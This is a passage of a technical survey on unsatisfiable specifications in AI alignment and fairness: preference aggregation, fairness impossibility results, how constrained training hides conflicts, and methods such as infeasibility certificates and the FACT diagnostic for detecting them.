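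The constraint "put a response first if a majority prefers it to every other" can be satisfied here, but the usual objective doesn't satisfy it. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This ranks responses by how many others they beat, and would put A first. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) make the more general point in *Differential Voting* that different training losses correspond to different voting rules, which satisfy different sets of conditions.

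Similarly, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the reward has to be a weighted sum of a response's features, the Bradley–Terry model and broad generalisations of it fail basic conditions, such as ranking one response above another if every annotator prefers the first. The paper also adapts a different voting rule to satisfy such conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm for the same kind of reward, with fewer violations than Bradley–Terry.

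Applying Arrow's theorem to the values of a single agent requires a further argument. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish combining several people's preferences from combining moral considerations within one agent. A condition that is compelling in the first case may not be in the second. For example, a designer would not want one annotator to overrule all the others, but may well want a ban on helping to build weapons to overrule every other consideration.

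### Three impossibility claims from 2026

A bandit problem is a learning task in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees the reward. In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) study a version in which every choice affects several people. In their example, two people get a reward of 1 from the first arm and nothing from the second, and a third person gets the reverse. The table shows how often an agent would choose each arm under three notions of fairness.

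| Aim | First arm | Second arm |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone an equal say | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Give everyone equal rewards | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Maximise the total reward | 1 | 0 |

No policy achieves all three aims, even if the agent knows all the rewards. With different rewards, a policy can achieve all three. For example, if all three people preferred the first arm and got 1 from it, always choosing it would do so. Weaker requirements can also be compatible in the original example. The policy that gives everyone an equal say earns 5/3 in total, 83% of the maximum, so a designer who asked for an equal say and at least 80% of the maximum would get both.

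*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a trade-off between equal performance across groups and low overall loss. Suppose the best possible rule is wrong 30% of the time for one group, which makes up 20% of people, and 5% of the time for everyone else. Its overall error rate is 10%. If the designer requires equal error rates, everyone's must be at least 30%, because the first group's can't go any lower. The designer can meet this requirement only by making decisions worse for the other 80%. The specification becomes unsatisfiable if the designer also demands an overall error rate of, say, at most 20%.

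Than also considers cases where a perfect rule exists but the agent has only limited data. For any learning method, there is some population on which the ratio of one group's expected cost to the other's is at least 1/4, with a floor to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. The bound allows a ratio of 1, which means equal costs, so it is weaker than the paper's description of unavoidable disparity suggests. Because a perfect rule satisfies the specification here, any shortfall comes from learning.

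Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim in *Mission Impossible*, arguing that no single policy can be morally acceptable to all cultural groups. Among other things, they assume that one group accepts some action that another rejects, but this is not enough to prove the claim. Suppose one group would accept a direct answer or an answer with a warning, and another would accept an answer with a warning or a referral to an expert. The groups disagree about two of the three actions, but an answer with a warning satisfies both. The proof needs a situation in which no action is acceptable to every group, and the conclusion then follows immediately.

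A variation on their argument does give a proof. Suppose three groups each have a different favourite action, which they rate at 1, and they rate every other action at 0.1. Each group requires an average rating of at least 0.5. Any action gets at most 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 in total, so no mixture of actions can average more than that. The requirements add up to 1.5, so no policy can meet them all. With only two such groups, choosing each favourite half the time gives both an average of 0.55, which meets both requirements.

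### Do all values conflict?

The fairness theorems provide many proved examples of reasonable-looking specifications that are unsatisfiable, but they don't show that every set of values conflicts. Eckersley offers a general claim about competing objectives only as a conjecture, and different aims can agree completely, as in the bandit whose first arm suits everyone.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the phrase "alignment tax" to a warning that training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest can weaken its other capabilities. The warning is about a possible effect of training. It doesn't show that any two of these values are incompatible, although helpfulness and harmlessness are often cited as values that must conflict.

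Suppose an agent must help with at least 90% of legitimate requests and at most 5% of malicious ones. All legitimate requests look ordinary, but so do 20% of malicious ones, and the agent can't tell them apart. If it helps with at least 90% of legitimate requests, it also helps with at least 90% of the malicious requests that look ordinary, which is at least 18% of all malicious requests. The two constraints are therefore jointly unsatisfiable.

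This proof doesn't use base rates, so it holds however rare malicious requests are. It would fail if the designer allowed help with up to 20% of malicious requests, or if only 5% of malicious requests looked ordinary. It would also fail if the agent could give a limited answer that counted as help for a legitimate user but was useless to an attacker.

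## What does training do when the constraints cannot all be met?

Training usually returns a policy even when the constraints cannot all be met. Most methods minimise a single number, and that number has a lowest value even if the constraints behind it contradict each other. The result can be a silent trade-off, in which the policy breaks some constraint by an amount nobody chose, without any warning. Two small problems, each with one adjustable number, x, show how this happens.

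### Weighted penalties

Suppose one norm requires x to be 0 and another requires it to be 1. A designer gives them weights w₀ and w₁ and trains to minimise

w₀x² + w₁(x − 1)².

The loss is smallest where its derivative, 2w₀x + 2w₁(x − 1), is zero, which gives x = w₁/(w₀ + w₁). With weights of 1 and 3, that is x = 0.75. Gradient descent repeatedly moves x a short way downhill, and with a step size of 0.05 it closes 40% of the remaining distance at every step. If x starts at 0, the loss falls from 3 to 0.75 and stays there.

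A loss that levels off above zero looks just like successful training, because the loss in most real tasks does the same. The designer has to log each penalty separately to see the conflict. At 0.75, x misses the first target by 0.75 and the second by 0.25, and neither miss shrinks with more training. The gradients of the two penalties are +1.5 and −1.5, so they cancel. If both norms had required 0.75, each gradient would have been zero. In a large neural network, however, gradients can also cancel because training has got stuck, so cancellation is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the norms conflict.

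The shape of the penalty matters as much as the weights, because it determines whether the norms share the shortfall. If the designer penalises the absolute distance from each target instead of its square, weights of 1 and 3 put x at exactly 1, which fully satisfies the heavier norm and leaves the entire shortfall on the lighter one. People often choose between the two shapes for numerical convenience, despite this difference.

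The same thing happens with fairness criteria. With Broward County's base rates, a tool with a PPV of 63% and an FNR of 35% in both groups had an FPR gap of 15.3 points. Suppose the FNRs stay at 35%, and the designer penalises the squares of the PPV gap and the FPR gap. If the PPVs move equally far from 63% in opposite directions, and the records allow these rates, the best solutions are:

| Weight on PPV gap | Weight on FPR gap | PPV gap | FPR gap |
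|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3.6 points | 10.4 points |
| 1 | 1 | 7.3 points | 5.4 points |
| 1 | 4 | 9.9 points | 1.8 points |

A designer who had no basis for choosing the weights and set both to 1 would get the middle row. Flags would be right 7 percentage points less often for white defendants than for Black defendants, and the tool would still wrongly flag Black defendants 5 points more often than white defendants.

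### Multipliers that never settle

The adaptive method that Ramirez and colleagues used is a form of Lagrangian training. Its adjustable weights, called multipliers, never fall below zero.

Suppose the task is to minimise (x − 0.5)², while x must be at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. Lagrangian training adjusts x to minimise

(x − 0.5)² + a(x − 0.4) + b(0.6 − x),

where a and b are the multipliers. After every step, it adds η(x − 0.4) to a and η(0.6 − x) to b, where η is the step size. If x starts at 0.5 and both multipliers start at 0, x misses each limit by 0.1, so each multiplier grows by 0.1η. Their effects on x cancel, so x stays where it is and the same thing happens at the next step. Together, the multipliers grow by 0.2η at every step, forever. With a step size of 0.01, they add up to 20 after 10,000 steps.

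Meanwhile the task loss is zero, so anyone watching only that would think training had gone perfectly. The multipliers' total also grows at the same rate for any x, because (x − 0.4) + (0.6 − x) = 0.2, as long as neither multiplier is stuck at zero. This sum is an infeasibility certificate, a combination of constraints that proves they conflict.

The outcome depends on technical settings such as step sizes. If a's step size is three times b's, x settles at 0.45, because the two multipliers grow equally fast there.

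Many designers also cap the multipliers. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) describes an earlier method that cuts off any multiplier above a fixed value. Suppose the cap is 1 for a and 10 for b. The multipliers rise together until a stops at 1. Then b continues to 1.2, where it stops because x has moved to 0.6 and meets the lower limit. Every curve is now flat, but x exceeds the upper limit by 0.2. If the designer swaps the caps, x settles at 0.4 and misses the lower limit instead. If the caps are equal, x stays at 0.5 and misses both limits.

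Rescaling can also hide the growth. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) trains agents to keep costs low while earning at least a required reward. Large multipliers made learning unstable, so the method adjusts the relative weights of reward and cost while keeping their combined size bounded. If no policy can earn the required reward, the relative weight on cost should shrink towards zero. The agent would then stop trying to reduce costs, even though no logged weight had become large.

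A designer should therefore log every violation and every multiplier separately, and record when a multiplier reaches its cap. Rising multipliers alone are weak evidence that the constraints cannot all be met, because an untrained agent normally breaks its constraints at first. The evidence is stronger if the multipliers keep rising steadily after the violations have stopped shrinking.

A solution may exist even when training returns a model that violates the constraints. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, explain that this kind of training can reach the right objective value and still return such a model. Guaranteeing feasibility requires choosing at random among all the models produced during training. Random choice wouldn't help in the example, because the average of x would still have to be both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6.

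*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a controller may fail to satisfy its constraints: imperfect training and badly designed constraints. In a simulated emergency-braking task, a policy trained for 50 steps broke its constraint, but one trained for 10,000 steps satisfied it. Another controller planned only a few steps ahead and reached states from which it could no longer brake in time. Better optimisation would not have helped that controller, but planning further ahead did.

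### What a fairness toolkit returned

Tests on real data show similar problems with a method that adjusts a model after training. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the Fairlearn software library that sets a separate threshold for each group. The eight evaluations covered areas such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education, though two used the same law school data.

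One of the constraints, statistical parity, can always be satisfied on its own with separate thresholds for each group, if the tool can also choose at random between thresholds. Yet 9 of the 21 adjusted models still had gaps of more than 10 percentage points between groups when the tool returned them.

Some of these gaps came from tiny groups, such as the single Native American defendant in the COMPAS test data. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the constraint narrowed the gap for all six models trained on COMPAS and on an American income dataset, but five of the six gaps were still above 10 points. A designer who saw only those gaps could easily conclude that the constraint was impossible to meet when the model had only been poorly fitted.

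The constraint narrowed 9 of the 14 gaps that had been above 20 points and widened 3 of the 4 that had been below 5. The five exceptions among the large gaps disappeared when Narla either left out small groups or chose the thresholds on data the model had not been trained on. So the constraint worked better on large gaps than 9 out of 14 suggests, but it could still widen a small one.

Meeting the constraint could also have a large side effect. One model of loan defaults flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the adjustment, the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the ratio doesn't show that the model went from flagging under 4% of borrowers to flagging about 40% in every quarter, although only 20% defaulted. Narla notes that the tool also changed the objective to balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal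 weight. The constraint may therefore account for only part of the increase.

### Algorithms that can return no solution

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that can refuse to return a solution. They call them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure g, which is above zero when behaviour is unacceptable, and chooses a maximum failure probability δ. If the algorithm a produces the solution a(D) from data D, it must satisfy

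Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the data. With a δ of 5%, at most 5% of possible datasets may lead the algorithm to return an unacceptable solution. The algorithms in the paper work in three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass a safety test.
3. Use the second part to calculate a statistical bound on g. If the bound is low enough, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found."

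Thomas and colleagues tried this on 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting from entrance exams whether each student's average grade would be above 3.0. They enforced five definitions of fairness one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two definitions conflict. Two existing fairness methods always returned a classifier, but each violated at least one of the definitions. The Seldonian algorithms kept the probability of a violation within the chosen limit, and returned solutions once they had a reasonable amount of data.

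The same idea works for agents. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a standard algorithm often produced policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It kept the original treatment until there was high statistical confidence that a change would be safe.

"No Solution Found" can mean that the constraints conflict, but it can also mean that there is too little data. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page about the work gives both explanations. Take the earlier example of a 25% limit on the FPR and a tool that wrongly flags 20% of non-reoffenders in the test data. By Hoeffding's inequality, one of the bounds these algorithms use, the true rate is at most

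0.20 + √(ln 20 / 2n)

with 95% confidence, where n is the number of non-reoffenders. For 50 people, the bound is 37%, so the algorithm returns no solution. For 600, it is just under 25%, so the same tool passes.

Collecting more data can help to show whether the algorithm had too little data or the constraints truly conflict, since more data can't resolve a true conflict. If the algorithm still returns no solution, that doesn't prove a conflict, because the search may have chosen a poor candidate. An algorithm could also satisfy every guarantee by never returning a solution, so its users should check how often it returns one when they know the constraints can be satisfied.

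Refusing also requires a fallback. A patient can continue with the current treatment, but a court without a risk tool still has to decide whom to jail.

### Turning a cap into a test

A cap on the multipliers can hide a conflict between constraints, but it can also help prove that one exists. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues treat training as a game between two players. One chooses a classifier, or a random mixture of classifiers, to minimise the error rate plus the penalties. The other chooses multipliers, whose sum can't exceed a cap B, to maximise this total. The first player's task reduces to a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes count more than others.

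At the solution of the game, the second player puts the whole cap on the worst violation. The total is therefore the error rate plus B times that violation. If any classifier satisfied all the constraints, the first player could choose it and pay no penalty, so the total could not be more than 1, the highest possible error rate. This means that if the constraints are compatible,

worst violation ≤ 1/B.

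With a cap of 100, a worst violation of more than 1 percentage point proves that no allowed classifier or mixture meets the constraints on the training data. If the computer solves the game only approximately, this threshold is slightly higher.

The same argument shows that the limits of 0.4 and 0.6 are incompatible. If x must lie between 0 and 1, the task loss can't exceed 0.25. With a cap of 10 on the sum of the multipliers, compatible limits would leave a violation of at most 0.025, but the actual violation is 0.1.

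A designer still has to make this comparison. In the experiment by Thomas and colleagues, Fairlearn's version of the approach was one of two methods that always returned a classifier.

### Relaxing constraints at a stated price

Hounie and colleagues let training loosen the constraints, but make it pay for doing so. In the example, the limits become x ≤ 0.4 + u and x ≥ 0.6 − v, and training minimises

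(x − 0.5)² + (β/2)(u² + v²),

where β sets the price. The best solution is x = 0.5, with both limits relaxed by 0.1. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) shows that with this kind of price, each relaxation equals its multiplier divided by β. If β is 100, the multipliers therefore stop at 10 instead of growing forever.

The designer can also set a different β for each limit. If β is 300 for the upper limit and 100 for the lower one, x settles at about 0.45. Unequal step sizes gave the same result earlier, but here the result follows from the designer's stated judgement that breaking the upper limit is worse.

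A relaxation above zero doesn't prove that the constraints conflict, because training also relaxes compatible constraints when meeting them fully would worsen the objective. Suppose the only limit is x ≤ 0.4, which is easy to satisfy. Training relaxes it by 0.05 when β is 2 and by only 0.002 when β is 100. When both limits apply, the relaxations add up to at least 0.2 whatever the value of β. Repeating the training with larger values of β is therefore a useful check, since relaxations that don't shrink towards zero suggest a conflict.

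Hounie and colleagues tested their method on federated learning, in which many clients, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their data. They required that no client's loss be much higher than the average. As they raised the penalty for relaxing these constraints, the relaxations vanished, which suggests that the constraints were hard to meet but could all be met together.

The method relaxed the constraint most for clients with many examples of rare classes. Hounie and colleagues ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared those with the same rank. In one test on images of clothing, accuracy was higher than under strict constraints at 92% of the ranks, by up to 4.8 points, but 23.3 points lower at one rank. The method had relaxed a constraint meant to protect the worst-off clients mainly where it was hardest to meet. That may be efficient, but if the clients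 were groups of people, they could fairly object.

The designer still has to choose how heavily to penalize relaxing each constraint. Hounie and colleagues show that if this penalty is proportional to the relaxation, their method is equivalent to using fixed penalties for violating the constraints whenever the constraints have no slack. The method's main advantage for finding conflicts is that it returns a separate relaxation for every constraint.

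*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) extended the idea to agents, searching for a policy and suitable constraint levels together. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies it to language models, with a separate constraint for each training example. Suppose two examples require different answers to the same prompt, each with a probability of at least 90%. The probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so if relaxing either constraint carries the same quadratic penalty, each answer would get 50% and each constraint would be relaxed by 40 percentage points. The designer could find this pair by sorting the examples by how much their constraints were relaxed.

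### Ranking the constraints

Another option is to rank the constraints in advance. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) train agents to maximise the most important reward, then use the second only to choose among policies that maximise the first, and so on.

If the upper limit of 0.4 takes priority over the lower limit of 0.6, x ends up at 0.4 and misses the lower limit by 0.2. If the priority is reversed, x ends up at 0.6. In both cases the designer has openly chosen which limit is violated, and the remaining violation of 0.2 shows that the limits conflict, provided the search was thorough.

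A strict ranking can sacrifice a lot on a lower-ranked norm for a tiny gain on a higher one. Suppose a court ranks equal FPRs above catching reoffenders. One policy has an FPR gap of 1.00 points and catches 20% of reoffenders, while another has a gap of 1.01 points and catches 70%. Under a strict ranking, the court would have to choose the first. It could avoid this by treating gaps within a small tolerance as equal, but it would then have to choose the tolerance. It would also need another way to settle conflicts between norms of equal rank.

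### Conflicts inside preference labels

When developers train a chatbot on preferences, annotators settle conflicts between principles one case at a time, and the developers may never write down a weight or a penalty.

Suppose annotators compare a more helpful response with a more cautious one 100 times and choose the cautious one 70 times. The Bradley–Terry model then assigns the cautious response a reward about 0.85 higher, which is ln(70/30). The chatbot's training balances this reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give either response and the penalty's weight is 1, the trained chatbot gives the cautious response 70% of the time. If the weight is 0.1, the odds become nearly 5,000 to 1, so the chatbot almost always gives the cautious response even though annotators preferred the helpful one in 30% of comparisons.

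The reward model's loss doesn't show this. Its minimum on these 100 cases is 0.61, but the minimum would be the same if everyone preferred caution and 30% of the labels were mistakes.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often principles conflict. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which of two responses better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty," or whether neither did. They did this for 2,354 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 16,422 from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In the rest, the principles either agreed or favoured neither response.

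For each conflict, the researchers recorded which principle the human choice agreed with. They then calculated each principle's priority much like a chess rating, treating each conflict as a game between two principles. In the Anthropic data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low. The human choices therefore reflected a rough order of priority that nobody had written down, though no principle always won.

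When the principles agreed, human choices still went against them in 29% of cases in the Anthropic data and 14% in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but some may have other explanations, since the annotators had not been given these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. GPT-4o's choices went against the principles in less than 1% of these cases, but it was largely being compared with itself.

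Buyl and colleagues found that reward models matched the annotators' priorities more closely than the language models trained with them did. In the Anthropic data, two reward models they had trained ranked 14% and 21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the annotators. The language models they then trained with those rewards reversed 71% and 44% of pairs, slightly more than the 69% and 39% before training. The first language model also chose against the agreed principles about two-thirds of the time, worse than guessing. It may have been bad at comparing responses, so its score is weak evidence of how it would behave in a conversation.

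The discretion remains when the annotator is an AI. In an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compared responses using one principle at a time, drawn from a list. If the draw is random, the number of wordings of each principle acts as its weight. With three wordings of a harm principle and one of a helpfulness principle, the model would use the harm principle to settle three-quarters of the conflicts between them.

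A forced choice can also create a preference where there was none. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 language models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing two values in the abstract. The models gave one of these answers 48% to 100% of the time.

Buyl and colleagues counted cases in which neither of two particular responses was better on every principle. These cases don't establish their stronger claim that principles inevitably conflict, so that no response can follow all of them. In one of their illustrations, "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, while "See a doctor" does more to refer the user to an expert, but a third response could recommend both.

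## How can fairness constraints be checked from base rates before training?

Using only each group's size and base rate, a designer can often tell before training whether fairness criteria for yes-or-no decisions conflict. Kim and colleagues designed the FACT diagnostic for this. They give the example of an engineer who must build a loan model under a regulator's fairness rules and tries one training method after another, although limits in the task and the data may make the rules impossible to satisfy.

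### Criteria as equations

FACT stands for "fairness-confusion tensor", which is the groups' confusion matrices stacked together. With two groups, the stack holds eight numbers: the true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN) in each group. Take two groups of 100 defendants with Broward County's base rates, so that 51 people reoffend in group 1 and 39 in group 2. The totals are then known:

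TP₁ + FN₁ = 51, FP₁ + TN₁ = 49, TP₂ + FN₂ = 39, FP₂ + TN₂ = 61.

Each criterion adds an equation:

| Criterion | Equation | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | TP₁ + FP₁ = TP₂ + FP₂ | Linear |
| Equal TPRs | TP₁/51 = TP₂/39 | Linear |
| Equal FPRs | FP₁/49 = FP₂/61 | Linear |
| Predictive parity | TP₁ · FP₂ = TP₂ · FP₁ | Quadratic |

The designer uses a solver to check whether any eight nonnegative numbers satisfy both the chosen criteria and the totals. If none do, no tool can meet the criteria, however it is trained. Linear equations are easy to solve, but predictive parity is harder because its equation multiplies unknowns together.

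Calibration fits the same scheme if the tool has only two scores. Suppose it gives 0.6 to people it flags and 0.3 to everyone else. Kim and colleagues prove that calibration then allows at most one solution. Each group's average score must equal its base rate, so the tool has to flag 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. That gives TPRs of 82% and 46%, and FPRs of 57% and 20%. If the lower score were 0.4, there would be no solution, because group 2's average of 0.39 would be below both scores.

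Kim and colleagues used this solution to work out which criteria a two-score tool can satisfy alongside calibration. These are some of their results for unequal base rates:

| Added to calibration | Possible only if |
|---|---|
| Equal TPRs | The lower score is 0 |
| Equal FPRs | The upper score is 1 |
| Equal TPRs and equal FPRs | The lower score is 0 and the upper score is 1 |
| Statistical parity | Never |

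If the lower score is 0, no unflagged person reoffends, so the tool flags every reoffender in both groups. If the upper score is 1, the tool has no false positives in either group.

Another row of the paper's table adds predictive parity as well as statistical parity, and requires the groups to have the same number of people and the same number of positives. This condition is too strong. With two scores, calibration already makes the PPV equal to the upper score in both groups, so predictive parity adds no further constraint. The proof appears to contain an algebraic slip.

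### How much accuracy the criteria cost

FACT can also estimate the best accuracy achievable at a given level of unfairness. Kim and colleagues tried this on Adult, an American census dataset used for predicting income, with men and women as the groups. For error-rate balance, they found that accuracy starts to drop only when the permitted fairness gap is below 0.01.

FACT multiplies each gap in rates by the sizes of the classes involved and then squares the product, so that figure doesn't mean a gap of one percentage point. In the two groups of 100, a gap of 20 points in TPR would count as only about 0.0001. So the result doesn't show that a designer can bring men's and women's error rates within a point of each other without a tradeoff.

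FACT's curve also measures accuracy loss relative to the best possible classifier, which Kim and colleagues take to be wrong about 12% of the time on Adult. That error rate can't be calculated from the totals alone, because it depends on how well the records predict each person's outcome.

### A solution that flags nobody

Suppose a court wants equal TPRs, equal FPRs and a PPV of 60% in both groups. Fixing the PPV makes predictive parity linear, since a PPV of 60% means two false positives for every three true positives. Let t be the shared TPR and f the shared FPR. Group 1 has 51t true positives and 49f false positives, and group 2 has 39t and 61f, so

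49f = 34t and 61f = 26t.

Dividing by 49 and 61 gives f = 0.694t and f = 0.426t. Both equations can hold only if t and f are zero, so a solver will report that the constraints are feasible and return a tool that flags nobody.

The designer can exclude this solution with the floor suggested earlier, a TPR of at least 50%. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, instead require the tool to flag at least some small share of each group. Any positive minimum exposes the conflict when the criteria must hold exactly, but a small one may not when there is a tolerance. If the court allows the FPRs to differ by 5 points, the constraints have solutions with TPRs up to about 19%, so a solver can still return a tool that misses four in five reoffenders. The floor should be the lowest TPR at which the tool would be worth using.

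### The infeasibility certificate

With the floor, the solver reports that the problem is infeasible. The designer can confirm this by hand:

1. Group 1 requires f − 0.694t = 0.
2. Group 2 requires f − 0.426t = 0.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.268t = 0.
4. The floor requires t ≥ 0.5, so 0.268t ≥ 0.134.
5. Together, these give 0 ≥ 0.134, which is false.

The certificate is the set of weights that produce the contradiction: −1 on the first equation, 1 on the second and 0.268 on the floor. Anyone can check it without trusting the solver or knowing how the solver works. Every system of linear equations and inequalities with no solution has a certificate like this.

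The same argument rules out every shared PPV below 100%, not just 60%. For a PPV of v, the number 0.268 becomes 0.40 · (1 − v)/v, where 0.40 is the difference between the groups' base-rate odds. This is positive whenever v is below 100%.

### Finding the minimal conflicting set

Real specifications contain many constraints, most of which may have nothing to do with the conflict. For example, the court might also want the tool to flag at most 60% of each group. To isolate the conflict, the designer can remove the constraints one at a time, run the solver after each removal, and put a constraint back only if the remaining ones no longer conflict.

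| Constraint removed | A solution to the rest |
|---|---|
| At most 60% flagged | None, so this constraint stays out |
| Equal TPRs | TPRs of 50% and 82%, FPR of 35% in both groups |
| Equal FPRs | TPR of 50% in both groups, FPRs of 35% and 21% |
| PPV of 60% in group 1 | TPR of 50% and FPR of 21% in both groups, PPV of 71% in group 1 |
| PPV of 60% in group 2 | TPR of 50% and FPR of 35% in both groups, PPV of 48% in group 2 |
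| TPR of at least 50% | Nobody flagged |

The last five constraints form a minimal conflicting set, meaning that they can't all hold but any four of them can. Relaxing the 60% limit therefore wouldn't resolve the conflict, and the court can compare what it would gain by dropping each of the five.

A specification may have several minimal sets of conflicting constraints, and the order in which the designer removes constraints determines which set the check finds. The designer therefore has to run the check again after resolving each conflict.

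### What the records allow

Passing this check isn't enough, because the rates must also be attainable from the information the tool will have. Perfect prediction, for example, fits the totals for any pair of groups, but no court has records good enough to make it possible.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) showed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* how to find the attainable rates using ROC curves. A ROC curve plots a score's TPR against its FPR as the threshold varies. Choosing at random between two thresholds can give any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. The useful rates attainable in a group therefore fill the area between the curve, extended by these lines, and the diagonal, where TPR equals FPR and the tool is no better than chance. Equal error rates require both groups to be at the same point, so the designer must choose a point that lies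 in both groups' areas.

In the earlier example, 60% of people with a high-risk record reoffend, compared with 20% of people with a low-risk record. Group 1 has 50 people with each kind of record, and group 2 has 20 people with high-risk records and 80 with low-risk records.

| Rule | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: flag all high-risk records | 33% | 75% |
| Group 2: flag all high-risk records | 11% | 43% |
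| Group 1: flag two-thirds of high-risk records | 22% | 50% |
| Group 2: flag all high-risk and one-eighth of low-risk records | 22% | 50% |

The last two rows give both groups the same error rates, at the point where the edges of the two areas cross. Suppose the court requires equal error rates, with a TPR of at least 60% and an FPR of at most 25%. The base rates allow this, but with these records, the highest TPR that both groups can reach at an FPR of 25% is about 52%.

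Equalizing error rates also has drawbacks in this example. The tool must randomly leave a third of the people with high-risk records in group 1 unflagged, and randomly flag one in eight people with low-risk records in group 2. It also has to know which group each person belongs to. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, a useful tool with equal error rates always exists if it can make random choices like these. But its performance is never better than the weakest performance in any group, and is often worse.

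If the score is each person's true probability of reoffending, given their record and group, the common area contains every combination of error rates that any tool could achieve equally across groups. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best tool satisfying such a criterion can always work from that probability and the person's group alone. With a weaker score, finding no solution shows only that this score is inadequate, and there might be a solution with a better model.

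*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) shows that when records take finitely many values, the attainable combinations of error rate and TPR gap form a convex polygon, with deterministic rules at its corners. A computer can search this polygon efficiently using linear programming.

### Checking several criteria at once

Jiang and Dobriban combine these areas with the criteria in a single check. They pick a central value for the PPV, require every group's PPV to be within half the tolerance of it, and solve a linear program over the attainable rates. They then repeat this for a range of central values.

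They tested the method on COMPAS data with scores from a small neural network. They allowed gaps of up to 5 points in the share flagged, the TPR, the FPR and the PPV. In this test they did not constrain the false omission rate (FOR), which is the share of unflagged people who have the outcome.

| On test data | No constraints | Four constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 61% |
| Gap in share flagged | 28 points | 5 points |
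| TPR gap | 27 points | 3 points |
| FPR gap | 19 points | 5 points |
| PPV gap | 7 points | 7 points |
| FOR gap | 3 points | 15 points |

The PPV gap stayed slightly above the tolerance, though the excess was within the variation between runs. Even a version of the method with access to the test outcomes reached only 62% accuracy, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the constraints rather than estimation errors.

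A check covers only the criteria on its list, as the growth in the FOR gap shows and as Matsui Smola and Smola proved in general. When Jiang and Dobriban included FOR in an experiment on income data with five groups, they often found no solution at a tolerance of 5 points. They then raised the tolerance to 10 points and constrained only the TPR, PPV and FOR. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, and the unconstrained FPR gap rose from 9 points to 57.

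Their software also relaxes the tolerances slightly when it would otherwise find no solution. This is convenient for someone who needs a classifier, but a designer looking for conflicts should record every relaxation. Otherwise the check could resolve a conflict without the designer noticing, as training does.

### Decisions from calibrated scores

If calibrated scores already exist, perhaps from an earlier tool, the designer can check whether decisions based on them can have equal PPVs and equal FORs across the two groups. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) worked out exactly which pairs of PPV and FOR are attainable. For any share of people to flag, the best rule flags those with the highest scores first and, if necessary, uses a lottery among people tied at the cutoff. Mixing this rule with random flagging gives the less informative pairs. A pair works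 for both groups if it is attainable in each.

In the loan example, if the lender approves only applicants with the top score of 0.75, the PPV is 75% in both groups. The FOR, which is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, is 43% for orange applicants and 45% for blue ones. The lender can equalise the FOR at 45% by refusing about 3 of the 40 top-scoring orange applicants at random.

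Sometimes the groups can't reach the same pair of positive predictive value (PPV) and false omission rate (FOR). If nobody in group 2 has a score above 0.5, for example, the PPV there can't exceed 50%, whichever people the tool flags. In group 1, where the base rate is 51%, any rule that does better than chance has a PPV above 51%. The two groups can then have equal PPVs and FORs only in degenerate cases, such as when the tool treats everyone in one group the same. Benger and Ligett warn that exact solutions may be less common with more groups, since every group must be able to reach the same pair.

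They also applied the method to FICO credit scores for Black and white borrowers. The most accurate rule without constraints was right 88.2% of the time. Its positive predictive value (PPV) was 79% for Black borrowers and 91% for white borrowers, and its false omission rate (FOR) was 13% and 20%, respectively. The best rule with both rates equal across the groups had a PPV of 91%, an FOR of 23% and an accuracy of 86.8%. Accuracy fell slightly, but refused applicants in both groups were more likely to be people who would have repaid.

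### Estimating the best trade-off without a model

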